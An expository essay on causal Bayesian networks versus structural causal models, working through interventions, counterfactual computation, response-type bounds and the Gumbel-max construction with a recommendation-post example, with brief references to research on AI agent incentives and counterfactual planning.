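# Causal Bayesian Networks, Structural Causal Models and Influence Diagrams: Where the Randomness Sits and What That Means for Analysing Agent Incentives

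## Two kinds of causal model and where each puts chance

A causal model is a mathematical description of which features of a system influence which others. People can use it to predict what will happen if someone changes one of those features, and to work out what would have happened if things had gone differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the field grew out of the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the biologist Sewall Wright, and economists, epidemiologists, philosophers and computer scientists have since added to it.

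Two forms of causal model are in wide use. Both use a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, but they put chance in different places. In a causal Bayesian network, a variable responds to its causes with some randomness of its own, and a table gives the probabilities. In a structural causal model (SCM), a variable responds to its causes by a fixed rule, and all the randomness comes from noise, meaning outside factors that the modeller has left out.

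For many purposes the difference is only one of notation. It matters for questions about what would have happened in a particular case, including some questions about an AI system's incentives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) studies which variables an optimal decision-maker will respond to or seek to influence, and it uses SCMs partly because they handle such questions better.

We can compare the two forms using one of their examples, simplified to two variables and given illustrative numbers. A recommendation system shows a user a post, D, which is either apolitical (D=0) or political (D=1). The user's opinion, O, then either shifts (O=1) or stays the same (O=0). The probability of a shift is 0.3 after an apolitical post and 0.6 after a political one.

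### Graphs, tables and the joint distribution

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. If no path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes reachable from it by following the arrows. Here the graph is D → O, so D is the only parent of O and has no parents itself.

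Each variable then gets a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its values for each combination of its parents' values. The table for O has two rows:

| Post | Opinion stays (O=0) | Opinion shifts (O=1) |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical (D=0) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Political (D=1) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The table for D needs only one row. Suppose the platform shows a political post half the time. Multiplying the tables together gives the joint distribution, meaning the probability of every combination of values:

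P(D, O) = P(D) × P(O | D)

A political post followed by a shift has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A political post with no shift has probability 0.20, an apolitical post with a shift 0.15, and an apolitical post with no shift 0.35. With more variables, the joint probability is still the product of each variable's probability given its parents. A Bayesian network is a DAG together with conditional probability tables whose product is the joint distribution.

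The factorised form needs far fewer numbers than a direct listing once the system grows. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (Pearl, 2009) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard example throughout. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. With four seasons and four yes-or-no variables there are 64 combinations, so a direct listing needs 63 independent probabilities, while the tables in the factorised form need 17.

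### Reading independence off the graph

The saving comes from missing arrows. No arrow runs from the season to slipperiness, which encodes the assumption that the season affects slipperiness only through the other variables. A graphical test called d-separation finds all the independencies that a DAG's missing arrows imply.

The test applies to every path between two variables when the values of some set of other variables, Z, are already known. A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows, whichever way they point. Whether it carries information depends on the nodes along it, and there are three arrangements to check.

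- In a chain, such as rain → wet → slippery, information flows until someone learns the middle variable. Once it is known that the pavement is wet, news of rain adds nothing about how slippery it is.
- In a fork, such as rain ← season → sprinkler, the two ends are related through their common cause, and knowing the season blocks the path.
- A collider, such as rain → wet ← sprinkler, works the other way round. The path is blocked to begin with, and it opens when someone learns the middle variable or any of its descendants. If the pavement is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler becomes the likelier explanation.

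If Z blocks every path between two variables, then Z d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. The season d-separates rain from sprinkler, but adding slipperiness to Z breaks the separation because slipperiness is a descendant of the collider. If Z does not d-separate two variables, they are dependent given Z in at least one distribution that fits the graph. Pearl adds that they are dependent in almost all such distributions, because exact cancellation would require finely tuned probabilities.

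The full version of the post example has a third variable, the user's clicks, with arrows into it from both the post and the opinion. Conditioning on the opinion blocks the chain from post to opinion to clicks, but it does not d-separate the post from the clicks, because the direct arrow between them remains.

### Interventions, and what makes a network causal

So far, the arrows have not had to represent causation. We could also draw O → D, with a probability of 0.45 that the opinion shifts, and a probability that the post was political of 2/3 if the opinion shifted and 4/11 if it did not. Multiplying these tables gives the same four joint probabilities as before, so no amount of observing users could distinguish the two networks.

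The original and reversed networks can give different probabilities under an intervention. An intervention, written do(X=x), sets X to x from outside. In a network, it replaces the table for X with one that puts probability 1 on x and leaves all the other tables unchanged. Under do(D=1), where the platform shows everyone a political post, the original network keeps its table for O and gives a shift probability of 0.6. In the reversed network, the same intervention cuts the arrow into D, so the shift probability stays at 0.45. At most one of these probabilities can match what happens when the platform shows everyone the post.

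A causal Bayesian network is a network that gets such predictions right. Pearl's definition has three conditions, which must hold for every possible intervention:

1. The distribution after the intervention still factorises along the graph.
2. Each variable that the intervention sets takes its assigned value with probability 1.
3. Every other variable keeps its old probabilities given its parents.

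One set of tables therefore covers every intervention. The distribution after do(X=x) is the original product with the factor for X removed and X set to x in the remaining factors. This assumes that each table describes a separate mechanism that can change while the others stay the same. Even perfect knowledge of the joint distribution would not establish that assumption.

The same operation distinguishes observing a variable from intervening on it. If an analyst observes that a user's opinion has shifted, the probability that the post was political rises from 0.5 to 0.30/0.45, or 2/3. If a friend instead shifts the user's opinion through a long conversation, that is do(O=1), and the probability of a political post stays at 0.5 because the conversation has no effect on what the platform showed. *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2025) gives a starker example. A thermometer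 needle points up exactly when the sun is up, so the probability of sun given a raised needle is 1. When somebody pushes the needle up by hand, the probability of sun is 0.5, the same as when they push it down.

In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) also define soft interventions, which replace a variable's table with another instead of fixing its value. If the platform cuts political posts from half of the total to a tenth, the table for D changes but the table for O does not, and the overall probability of a shift falls from 0.45 to 0.33.

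### The structural causal model

An SCM, as Everitt and colleagues define it, has four parts: a set of exogenous variables, or noise, which stand for whatever the model leaves out; a set of endogenous variables, which the model is about; a structural function for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution over the noise. Each function takes the values of the endogenous variable's parents and of that variable's own noise variable, and returns exactly one value. The dependencies between variables must not form a cycle, and the noise variables must be mutually independent, a condition known as independent errors.

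For the post example, let ε^O be a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The structural function for O is then:

- if D=0, O=1 when ε^O is at most 3, and O=0 otherwise;
- if D=1, O=1 when ε^O is at most 6, and O=0 otherwise.

The post needs a noise variable too. Let ε^D be a fair coin, 0 or 1, and let D simply equal ε^D. Laid out by noise value, the function for O looks like this:

| Value of ε^O | Probability | Opinion after an apolitical post | Opinion after a political post |
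|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.3 | shifts | shifts |
| 4 to 6 | 0.3 | stays | shifts |
| 7 to 10 | 0.4 | stays | stays |

The values of the two noise variables determine everything else. For example, if ε^D = 1 and ε^O = 5, the post is political and the opinion shifts. The probability of any outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the noise settings that produce it. There are 20 settings here, each with probability 0.05. Six of them produce a political post and a shift, so the probability of that outcome is 0.30, the same as in the tables.

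Interventions work on functions much as they work on tables. The intervention do(D=1) replaces the function for D with the constant 1 and leaves the function for O and the noise distribution unchanged. Unlike the network, the SCM also defines a potential response O_d(ε), the value that O would take under do(D=d) with the noise held at ε. For a user with ε^O = 5, O_0(ε) is 0 and O_1(ε) is 1, so the model specifies what would happen after either post for the same user.

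Requiring errors to be independent is a restriction, and other definitions do without it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) allows noise variables to depend on one another and several endogenous variables to share one. It calls a model Markovian only if the noise behind each variable is independent of the rest. Suppose, for example, that in election weeks the platform shows more political posts and users are also readier to change their minds. If the model leaves elections out, their effects are included in both ε^D and ε^O, which are then no longer independent. The usual remedy is to add the election to the model as a variable.

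For a user who has just seen a political post and has not yet reacted, the causal Bayesian network gives a 0.6 probability of a shift and a 0.4 probability of no shift. It doesn't distinguish the users who will shift from those who won't. In the SCM, the user's value of ε^O already determines whether they will shift, and the probability is 0.6 because six of the ten values lead to a shift. Pearl associates the SCM with Laplace's view that the laws of nature are deterministic and that randomness reflects our ignorance of the circumstances. He associates the network's probability tables with the view, familiar from quantum mechanics, that chance is in the laws themselves. Pearl prefers Laplace's view, partly because it fits human intuition and partly because some everyday causal concepts cannot be defined without it.

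### Three kinds of question

Those everyday concepts are counterfactual ones, and they belong to the last of three kinds of causal question. Bareinboim and colleagues label the three seeing, doing and imagining, and give medical examples. What does a symptom reveal about a disease? Will my headache go if I take aspirin? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? The post example has its own versions:

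| Kind | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | A user's opinion has shifted. How likely is it that the post was political? | 2/3 |
| Interventional | If the platform shows a political post, how likely is a shift? | 0.6 |
| Counterfactual | A user saw a political post and shifted. How likely is it that an apolitical post would have had the same result? | 1/2, with the function above |

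*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) says that interventional questions typically concern the outcome of an action someone might take, while counterfactual questions concern a case that has already happened. A joint distribution is enough to answer observational questions. Answering interventional questions also requires the causal graph, and answering counterfactual questions requires further information about the functions or the noise. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), graphs with a probability rule for each variable support reasoning up to interventions, and SCMs support it up to counterfactuals.

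Some counterfactual questions about the past have the same answer as an interventional one. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) includes in the counterfactual layer the distribution of an outcome under one treatment among people who received another. In this example, that is the rate at which users who saw a political post would have shifted after an apolitical one. The rate is 0.3, the same as under intervention, because with independent errors the post a user saw carries no information about ε^O. It becomes 1/2 only when the evidence includes how the user reacted.

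### Computing a counterfactual

Pearl's procedure for questions of the third kind has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Update the distribution of the noise on the evidence.
2. Intervene, by replacing the function of the variable in question with a constant.
3. Recompute the outcome, with the updated noise and the modified functions.

Take the user who saw a political post and shifted. The evidence rules out every value of ε^O above 6, and leaves 1 to 6 equally likely. Next set D to 0. With an apolitical post the opinion shifts only if ε^O is at most 3, and that covers three of the six remaining values, so the probability is 1/2. The other combinations of post and reaction go the same way:

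| What happened | Values of ε^O that remain | Probability of a shift had the post been of the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Political post, shift | 1 to 6 | 1/2 |
| Political post, no shift | 7 to 10 | 0 |
| Apolitical post, shift | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Apolitical post, no shift | 4 to 10 | 3/7 |

These answers are consistent with the interventional ones. Among users who saw a political post, 60% shifted and 40% did not. Weighting the answers by these shares gives 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the probability of a shift under do(D=0). The interventional probability is an average over users, and evidence about a particular user determines which part of the average applies to them.

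The order of the steps matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a patient who did not recover, and the same point applies to posts. Suppose the platform forces an apolitical post on a user and then observes a shift. Given that observation, the probability that the user shifted is 1. Suppose instead that the analyst sees only that some user shifted, without knowing which post they saw, and asks whether the user would have shifted with an apolitical post. Of the 20 noise settings, nine produce a shift, three with an apolitical post and six with a political one. In six of those nine, ε^O is at most 3, so the opinion would also have shifted under do(D=0), which gives a probability of 2/3.

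In this last case, the two noise variables started out independent but are dependent among the nine surviving settings, since ε^O = 5 now occurs only with a political post. They became dependent because the analyst observed O, the collider from earlier, which is affected by both ε^O and, through D, ε^D. The updating step therefore has to treat the noise variables jointly, even in a model with independent errors.

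A causal Bayesian network has no noise variables to update, so it cannot carry out the first step. The table's row for an apolitical post gives 0.3, but using that figure discards what the user's reaction showed about the user. The figure of 1/2 also depends on the function chosen for O, and many other functions fit the same table.

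## Turning probability tables into functions with noise

Unlike the table for O, an SCM specifies how the same user would react to each post. Converting the table into a function therefore requires adding information about how the two reactions are related, and more than one choice fits the table.

### Response types

A response type is a rule that gives the value a variable would take for every combination of its parents' values. If the variable has k possible values and its parents have m combinations of values, there are k^m response types. O has two possible values and one parent with two possible values, so it has 2² = 4 response types.

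To convert a whole network, the modeller goes through the variables one at a time:

1. List the variable's response types.
2. Give the variable a noise variable whose values are those types. The structural function applies whichever type the noise picks to the parents' actual values.
3. Choose probabilities for the types that reproduce the table. In each row, the types that lead to a given value must have probabilities that add up to the table's entry for that value.
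4. Make the noise variables independent of one another.

The decision analysts David Heckerman and Ross Shachter use the name "mapping variable" for noise of this kind.

Step 3 always has a solution. One solution treats the rows as independent draws, so each type's probability is the product of the table's entries for the values that type gives in each row. So every causal Bayesian network with finite tables has at least one matching SCM. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* credits Marek Druzdzel and Herbert Simon with showing in 1993 that a functional model can reproduce any Bayesian network's distribution, and adds that there are infinitely many such models except in pathological cases. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* proves that a matching SCM also exists when the variables are continuous.

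The types have k^m − 1 free probabilities, and the table imposes m(k − 1) constraints on them. When every entry in the table lies strictly between 0 and 1, the difference between these two numbers is how many probabilities the modeller still has to choose. For D, which has no parents, the difference is zero, so the fair coin was the only option. For O, it is one. A yes-or-no clicks variable with arrows from both the post and the opinion has 16 types, which leaves 11 probabilities to choose.

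For O, let t be the probability that a user's opinion shifts under either post. The table then determines the other three probabilities:

| Response type | After an apolitical post | After a political post | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shifts | shifts | shifts | t |
| Shifts only after a political post | stays | shifts | 0.6 − t |
| Shifts only after an apolitical post | shifts | stays | 0.3 − t |
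| Never shifts | stays | stays | 0.1 + t |

The probabilities of the two types that shift after an apolitical post add up to 0.3, and those of the two that shift after a political post add up to 0.6, whatever t is. No probability can be negative, so t can be anything from 0 to 0.3.

### One table, many counterfactuals

Suppose a user saw a political post and their opinion shifted. Epidemiologists and computer scientists use the term "probability of necessity" for the probability that the opinion would not have shifted if the user had seen an apolitical post instead, in which case the political post was necessary for the shift.

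The evidence leaves two response types, "always shifts" and "shifts only after a political post". Their combined probability is 0.6, and only users of the latter type would have kept their opinion. The answer is therefore (0.6 − t)/0.6, which runs from 0.5 when t = 0.3 up to 1 when t = 0. Three values of t show what the choice amounts to:

| | t = 0.3 | t = 0.18 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shifts | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0 |
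| Shifts only after a political post | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Shifts only after an apolitical post | 0 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Never shifts | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the opinion would have stayed put | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |

With t = 0.3 we get the function from the previous section, in which anyone who would shift after an apolitical post would also shift after a political one.

With t = 0.18, the two reactions are independent, since 0.18 = 0.3 × 0.6. A user's reaction to one post then gives no information about how they would have reacted to the other, so the counterfactual probability of no shift after an apolitical post is 0.7, the same as in the table. An analyst who reads the counterfactual off the table therefore implicitly assumes t = 0.18.

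With t = 0, there are no users who would shift whichever type of post they saw. Three users in ten would shift only if the post were apolitical, perhaps because political posts make them wary. So any user who shifted after a political post would not have shifted after an apolitical one.

All three models predict a shift rate of 0.3 under do(D=0) and 0.6 under do(D=1). A randomised experiment of any size could not distinguish the models, because each user sees only one of the posts. The data are consistent with any share from half to all of the shifts among users who saw political posts being ones that would not have happened with apolitical posts. For a user who saw a political post and didn't shift, the probability that an apolitical post would have shifted them is (0.3 − t)/0.4, where t is the share of users who would shift after either post. This probability can be anything from 0 to 0.75.

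Pearl's best-known example of the problem is more extreme. In a clinical trial, half the patients die and half recover, both among those who took the treatment and among those who didn't. Joe took it and died. Would he have recovered without it? *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the first chapter of Pearl's *Causality*, gives two models that both assign a probability of 0.25 to each combination of treatment and outcome. In the first, a coin toss decides who dies and the treatment affects nobody, so the probability that Joe would have recovered is 0. In the second, half of the patients die if and only if treated, and the other half die if and only if untreated. Joe must then belong to the half that the treatment kills, so the probability is 1.

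In the notation used here, t (now the probability of dying either way) can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and Pearl's models are the two ends of that range. The choice of graph also matters. Pearl draws the network without an arrow from treatment to death, because the treatment does not change the probability of dying. If the modeller converts the network using that graph, the function for death cannot take the treatment as an input, so the only possible model is the one in which the treatment affects nobody. To allow for the other model, the modeller has to include the arrow even though the table's two rows are identical.

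The forum discussion *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* includes a model with the same kind of function but a biased coin. The effect occurs in 75% of cases with the cause and 25% of cases without it, and in every case, changing the cause would have changed whether the effect occurred. The same two rates also fit a model in which a third of the cases with both cause and effect would have had the effect even without the cause.

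When asked whether people should stop using causal Bayesian networks, Pearl (2012) replied in *On Structural Equations versus Causal Bayes Networks* that the two kinds of model rarely differ and that the difference was too "minute" to be worth the argument, while pointing to the example of the trial. He seems right about predicting the effects of interventions. But for counterfactuals about individual cases, the opinion example suggests that the difference is common, since t is free whenever both shift rates lie strictly between 0 and 1.

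### Can anyone find out what t is?

Some statisticians think these questions are not worth asking. Philip Dawid called them metaphysical in 2000 and argued for limiting causal analysis to claims that experiments can test. Pearl replies that counterfactuals have testable implications if people's responses to treatment stay the same over time. In the trial, the share of treated patients who died but would have recovered without treatment would then equal the share of untreated survivors who will die if they are treated later.

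The same idea works for posts. We could show a political post to the users who saw an apolitical one and kept their opinion. If each user's response type stays the same, a fraction (0.6 − t)/0.7 of them will now shift, which is 3/7 for t = 0.3, 0.6 for t = 0.18 and 6/7 for t = 0, so we could work out t from the follow-up rate. This requires that the earlier post has no lasting effect and that the noise is a lasting feature of the user. If each user's reaction were drawn afresh every time, the follow-up rate would be 0.6 regardless of earlier reactions, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that t was 0.18.

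*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* agrees with Dawid that counterfactual assumptions cannot be tested, but disagrees about how to respond. It holds that a counterfactual assumption is an arbitrary choice because no experiment can show the same individual's outcome under both conditions. It argues that people will keep making this choice, since concepts such as harm and individual fairness depend on counterfactuals, and that they should make it openly. A later section discusses the separate question of whether the noise represents anything real.

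### Canonical representations

The ten-valued noise of the previous section and a four-valued noise that picks response types with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0.4 give formally different SCMs that agree on every counterfactual. The main theorems of *Canonical Representations* establish exactly when two SCMs with independent errors agree in this way.

The canonical representation of an SCM consists of the causal Bayesian network it implies and, for each variable, a joint distribution over that variable's responses to every combination of its parents' values. With finitely many values, this joint distribution is a probability for each response type. The paper proves that two SCMs give the same answers to all counterfactual questions if and only if they have the same canonical representation, and that every such representation comes from some SCM. In the opinion example, once the table is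 given, O's function and noise can affect answers only through t. Relabelling the noise values, or splitting one into several, does not change any answer.

The paper traces the idea of putting probabilities on response types to Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl, who used it in 1994 to calculate bounds on counterfactual probabilities.

The theorems also give reason for caution about a common assumption, made "without loss of generality", that a variable is an increasing function of a single continuous noise variable. The assumption doesn't restrict predictions of observations and interventions, since some function of that form fits any probability table. But it does determine the answer to a counterfactual calculation. In the opinion example, it amounts to setting t = 0.3.

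A medical example in the same paper shows how far apart the answers can be when variables are continuous. Patients receive a dose between 0 and 10, and their health follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that depends on the dose. The mean is about 7.8 for a dose of 4 and 9.7 for a dose of 6. Alice received a dose of 4, and her health was 5, well below the mean for that dose. What would it have been with a dose of 6?

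- If patients keep their rank, Alice would again have been 2.8 below the centre, at about 6.9.
- If ranks reverse between the two doses, she would have been 2.8 above it, at about 12.6.
- If the two outcomes have a correlation of about 0.61, which is the paper's intermediate case, her health would have followed a bell curve centred on about 8.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.8.

All three versions agree that raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves health by 1.9 on average.

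The paper proposes a two-step construction that keeps the choice separate from the data. First, the modeller gives each row of the table its own standard bell-curve variable and chooses how those variables correlate across rows. Then a fixed transformation, which depends only on the table, turns each variable into an outcome with the probabilities in its row. For the opinion table, correlations of 1, 0 and −1 give the three values of t above, 0.3, 0.18 and 0 respectively.

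### Assuming monotonicity

An analyst who needs a counterfactual answer can make an assumption about people's responses, adopt a standard form for the noise, or report the whole range of answers.

The usual assumption is monotonicity, which here means that a political post never prevents a shift that an apolitical post would have caused. The type "shifts only after an apolitical post" then has probability 0, so t = 0.3 and the answer is 0.5. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a general way to build such a model, which is to draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and let the outcome occur if the number is no greater than the table's entry for the actual parent values.

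Monotonicity has the advantage of being a claim about people that others can dispute. A psychologist who knows of users who hold their existing views more firmly after seeing political content has a reason to reject it. The shift rates cannot settle the dispute, because t = 0.3 fits them no better than any other value.

The recipe runs into trouble when a variable has more than two values, because the modeller has to line the values up in some order and the answer can depend on the order. Oberst and Sontag show this with four states and two actions:

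| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose the system ended up in state 2. With the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the random number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that interval belongs to state 3, so the system would certainly have ended up there. If we swap states 3 and 4 in the order, the same interval belongs to state 4 instead. The answer "state 3" is particularly odd, because the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged.

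### Fixing the noise with the Gumbel-max form

Oberst and Sontag's remedy is a condition they call counterfactual stability. The outcome can differ from the observed one only if the alternative action multiplies the new outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. The factor is 1 for state 2 (0.25 to 0.25), 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. So a system that reached state 2 could, under the alternative action, have reached state 2 or state 4, but not state 3.

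They then propose a form of noise that satisfies the condition. Each outcome gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus an independent random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The outcome with the highest score occurs. This method reproduces any probability table exactly. For a counterfactual, the analyst keeps the random draws that fit what happened and recalculates the scores with the other row's probabilities. In the four-state example, the system would have stayed in state 2 with probability 10/13, or about 0.77, and moved to state 4 otherwise.

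The method works with any existing probability model that has discrete states. Oberst and Sontag demonstrate it on a simulated sepsis ward. They look for individual patients whose outcome would probably have been very different under a treatment policy that an AI system has learned, so that doctors can review those cases and judge whether the prediction is believable.

For yes-or-no variables, Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max form gives 0.5 for the opinion question. For variables with more than two values, the form assumes much more than stability, the condition that motivates it. In the four-state example, stability rules out state 3 but allows any probability from 0 to 1 of staying in state 2. The 0.77 comes from the Gumbel distribution, and it is hard to see what fact about patients would justify that distribution. Oberst and Sontag say that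 data cannot test the assumptions.

### Reporting a range

The remaining option is to give the lowest and highest answers that fit the table, which are 0.5 and 1 for the opinion question. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) explains that an analyst can calculate a counterfactual exactly given probabilities for the underlying mechanisms, and can calculate bounds given only conditional probabilities for the observed variables. Finding the bounds is manageable for small models because there are finitely many response types. The table puts linear constraints on the probabilities of these types, so standard optimisation methods can find the smallest and largest answers.

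Bounds can be informative. If only 3% of users shifted after an apolitical post and 60% still shifted after a political one, the answer would lie between 0.95 and 1. In Pearl's trial, by contrast, the bounds are 0 and 1.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, argues for this approach in general. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, so an analyst can start with weak ones and show how much each added assumption narrows it. Maringgele also argues that a range can be more useful than an average. A teaching programme with no average effect may help some pupils and harm as many others, and bounds on the share who benefit allow for that possibility. Maringgele attributes the method's limited use partly to a shortage of usable software and of comparisons between algorithms, and provides a software package and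 tests on thousands of simulated models.

The number of response types becomes a problem in models of repeated decisions. In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action at each step, and a table gives the probabilities of the next state for each combination of current state and action. A response type has to name a next state for every combination, so with 10 states and 4 actions there are 10^40 types.

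Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, avoid the search by deriving formulas for the bounds. The formulas rely on an earlier result by Lally and others that each bound depends only on two rows of the table, the one for the state and action that occurred and the one for the alternative. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti also report that, without further assumptions, the bounds tend to be loose or to span the full range from 0 to 1, and that the looseness builds up over successive steps.

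They therefore add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and outcomes that could have occurred but didn't cannot become more likely. In Oberst and Sontag's four-state example, state 4 would then have a probability of at most 0.5, and since state 3 is ruled out, the probability of staying in state 2 would be between 0.5 and 1. The Gumbel-max figure of 0.77 is one value in that range. Lally and colleagues note that many studies simply assume the Gumbel-max form, and warn that this can lead to invalid conclusions.

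Lally and colleagues' main addition is to allow for errors in the table itself, which in practice come from limited data. In the opinion example, if each shift rate could be off by 0.05 in either direction, the lowest possible answer falls from 0.5 to 0.36. Even an analyst who assumes monotonicity would then get a range of answers, from 0.36 to 0.62. Lally and colleagues derive bounds that hold for every table within the margins of error and for every SCM that fits such a table and meets their assumptions. The bounds are exact in all but one case, where they are wider than necessary. They use these bounds to find the smallest set of changed actions that would have guaranteed a better result, for instance in a patient's treatment.

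If an analyst has no firm knowledge of how individuals respond, a range seems the most defensible answer. A standard noise form gives a single figure, but the extra precision comes from assuming that form.

### Holtman's dice

A counterfactual also depends on which parts of the noise the actual and hypothetical worlds share. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes AI safety mechanisms in which an agent plans within a deliberately altered model of the world. It introduces altered worlds with a dice game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. Both dice are ordinary in the factual world, f, but the red die has a six on every side in the counterfactual world, c. Holtman states that the counterfactual score S_c exceeds the factual score S_f with probability 5/6.

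This is correct if the green die lands the same way in both worlds, because the counterfactual score is then higher whenever the factual red die shows anything but a six. If someone throws the green die separately in each world, there are 216 equally likely combinations of the three ordinary throws, and S_c is higher in 160 of them, so the probability is about 0.74.

Holtman's definitions do not settle the choice between the two. Each diagram fixes the joint distribution of its own variables. An appendix adds that the random variables in all diagrams are functions on one finite set of possible outcomes, so the probability that S_c exceeds S_f has a definite value. But neither the definitions nor the appendix requires the green die to show the same number in c and f. Without that requirement, the probability could be anywhere from 15/36 to 35/36, depending on how the worlds are related. Holtman's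 forum version of the example, *Graphical World Models Counterfactuals and Machine Learning*, repeats that the notation allows one to write the 5/6 "without ambiguity". The labels show which world each score belongs to, but not the relationship between the worlds.

The gap is easy to fill, because Holtman intends the same counterfactuals as Pearl. An intervention then leaves the noise unchanged, so the green die has to match. The gap also doesn't affect Holtman's definition of an agent's best policy, because that definition uses expected utility within a single diagram.

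In the dice game, unlike the opinion example, the tables leave no response-type probabilities to choose, because the dice have no parents and fully determine the score. Once we assume that the two worlds share their noise, the answer must be 5/6. Even with the same assumption, the answer for the user whose opinion shifted can be anything from 0.5 to 1.

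## Turning functions back into tables, and whether either framework contains the other

Converting a table into a function required a choice about how a user's possible reactions are related. The reverse conversion requires no choice. For each combination of the parents' values, we add up the probabilities of the noise values that lead to each outcome:

P(O=o | D=d) = the sum of P(ε^O) over every value of ε^O that gives O=o when D=d

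Three of the ten noise values lead to a shift after an apolitical post and six after a political one, which recovers the probabilities 0.3 and 0.6. *Position* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) gives the same formula with an integral, for continuous noise. Repeating the sum for every variable and keeping the arrows between the modelled variables turns the whole SCM into a causal Bayesian network.

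### What the tables keep and what they lose

The tables keep all of the SCM's observational and interventional predictions. An intervention doesn't change the functions or noise of the other variables, so their tables stay the same. An analyst therefore gets the same result by intervening before or after summing over the noise.

*A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) has an example that shows what the tables lose. A diet affects a patient's body mass index (BMI) and cholesterol, and every variable is 0 or 1. Suppose 1 stands for being on the diet and for having a high BMI. For 60% of patients, the BMI variable equals the diet variable, and for the other 40% it is the opposite. Summing over the noise gives a 0.4 probability of high BMI without the diet and a 0.6 probability with it.

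In this SCM, the diet changes every patient's BMI, raising it for 60% of them and lowering it for 40%. But the same table fits an SCM in which the diet raises BMI for 20% of patients and does nothing to the rest, so we can't tell from the table which SCM it came from.

So going from a table to an SCM and back always returns the original table, but going from an SCM to a table and back can change the SCM. For example, take the SCM for posts with t = 0, in which no user would shift after both kinds of post. Summing gives the usual table. If we then convert the table back by treating its rows as independent draws, we get an SCM with t = 0.18. For a user who saw a political post and shifted, the probability that an apolitical post would not have shifted their opinion drops from 1 to 0.7.

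Such losses are normal, although the dice game is an exception. Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that information about observations almost always leaves some interventional questions open, and that information about interventions almost always leaves some counterfactual questions open.

Forré and Mooij explain the missing information using an operation called twinning. Twinning an SCM copies every modelled variable for the hypothetical world but keeps a single set of noise variables for both worlds. If someone with a headache wonders how they would feel had they drunk less beer, both copies of the headache depend on the same noise variables, which represent other causes such as the wine they drank or a knock to the head at rugby. An ordinary causal Bayesian network has no noise variables for the two worlds to share, so it cannot be twinned in this way.

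Deciding what the worlds share can make a large difference. Mlodozeniec and colleagues imagine a friend who took aspirin for a headache before an exam, and ask how long the headache would have lasted with a larger dose. In their model,

duration = (severity^b / dose^c) × ε

where b and c are constants and ε is noise. The severity of the headache is the same in both worlds. If ε stands for lasting features of the friend, such as age and weight, it should be the same too. But ε might instead stand for variation in how much active ingredient a tablet contains, and a different dose would have meant a different tablet.

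If c = 1 and both worlds share everything, doubling the dose would have exactly halved the duration, but if they share only the severity, the model gives a spread of possible durations. In the standard definition of an SCM counterfactual, the two worlds always share all the noise, which Forré and Mooij call "a very strong (and typically untestable) assumption".

### Why the errors have to be independent

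The summing formula weights each noise value by its overall probability. The result matches what an analyst observes only if the parents' values carry no information about the variable's own noise, which independent errors guarantee.

To see what happens without them, suppose that X and Y both copy a single fair coin. They always match, yet setting X has no effect on Y and setting Y has no effect on X. There are three possible graphs on X and Y alone, and each gets something wrong:

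| Graph | X and Y always match | Setting X leaves Y alone | Setting Y leaves X alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow | no | yes | yes |
| X → Y | yes | no | yes |
| Y → X | yes | yes | no |

In the first row, X and Y are independent and match only half the time. In the other two rows, the network reproduces the perfect correlation only by making one variable respond to the other. So no causal Bayesian network on these two variables matches the SCM. As *Causality in the human niche* (2025) explains, dependent noise terms generally add dependence between the modelled variables that the model's mechanisms do not account for.

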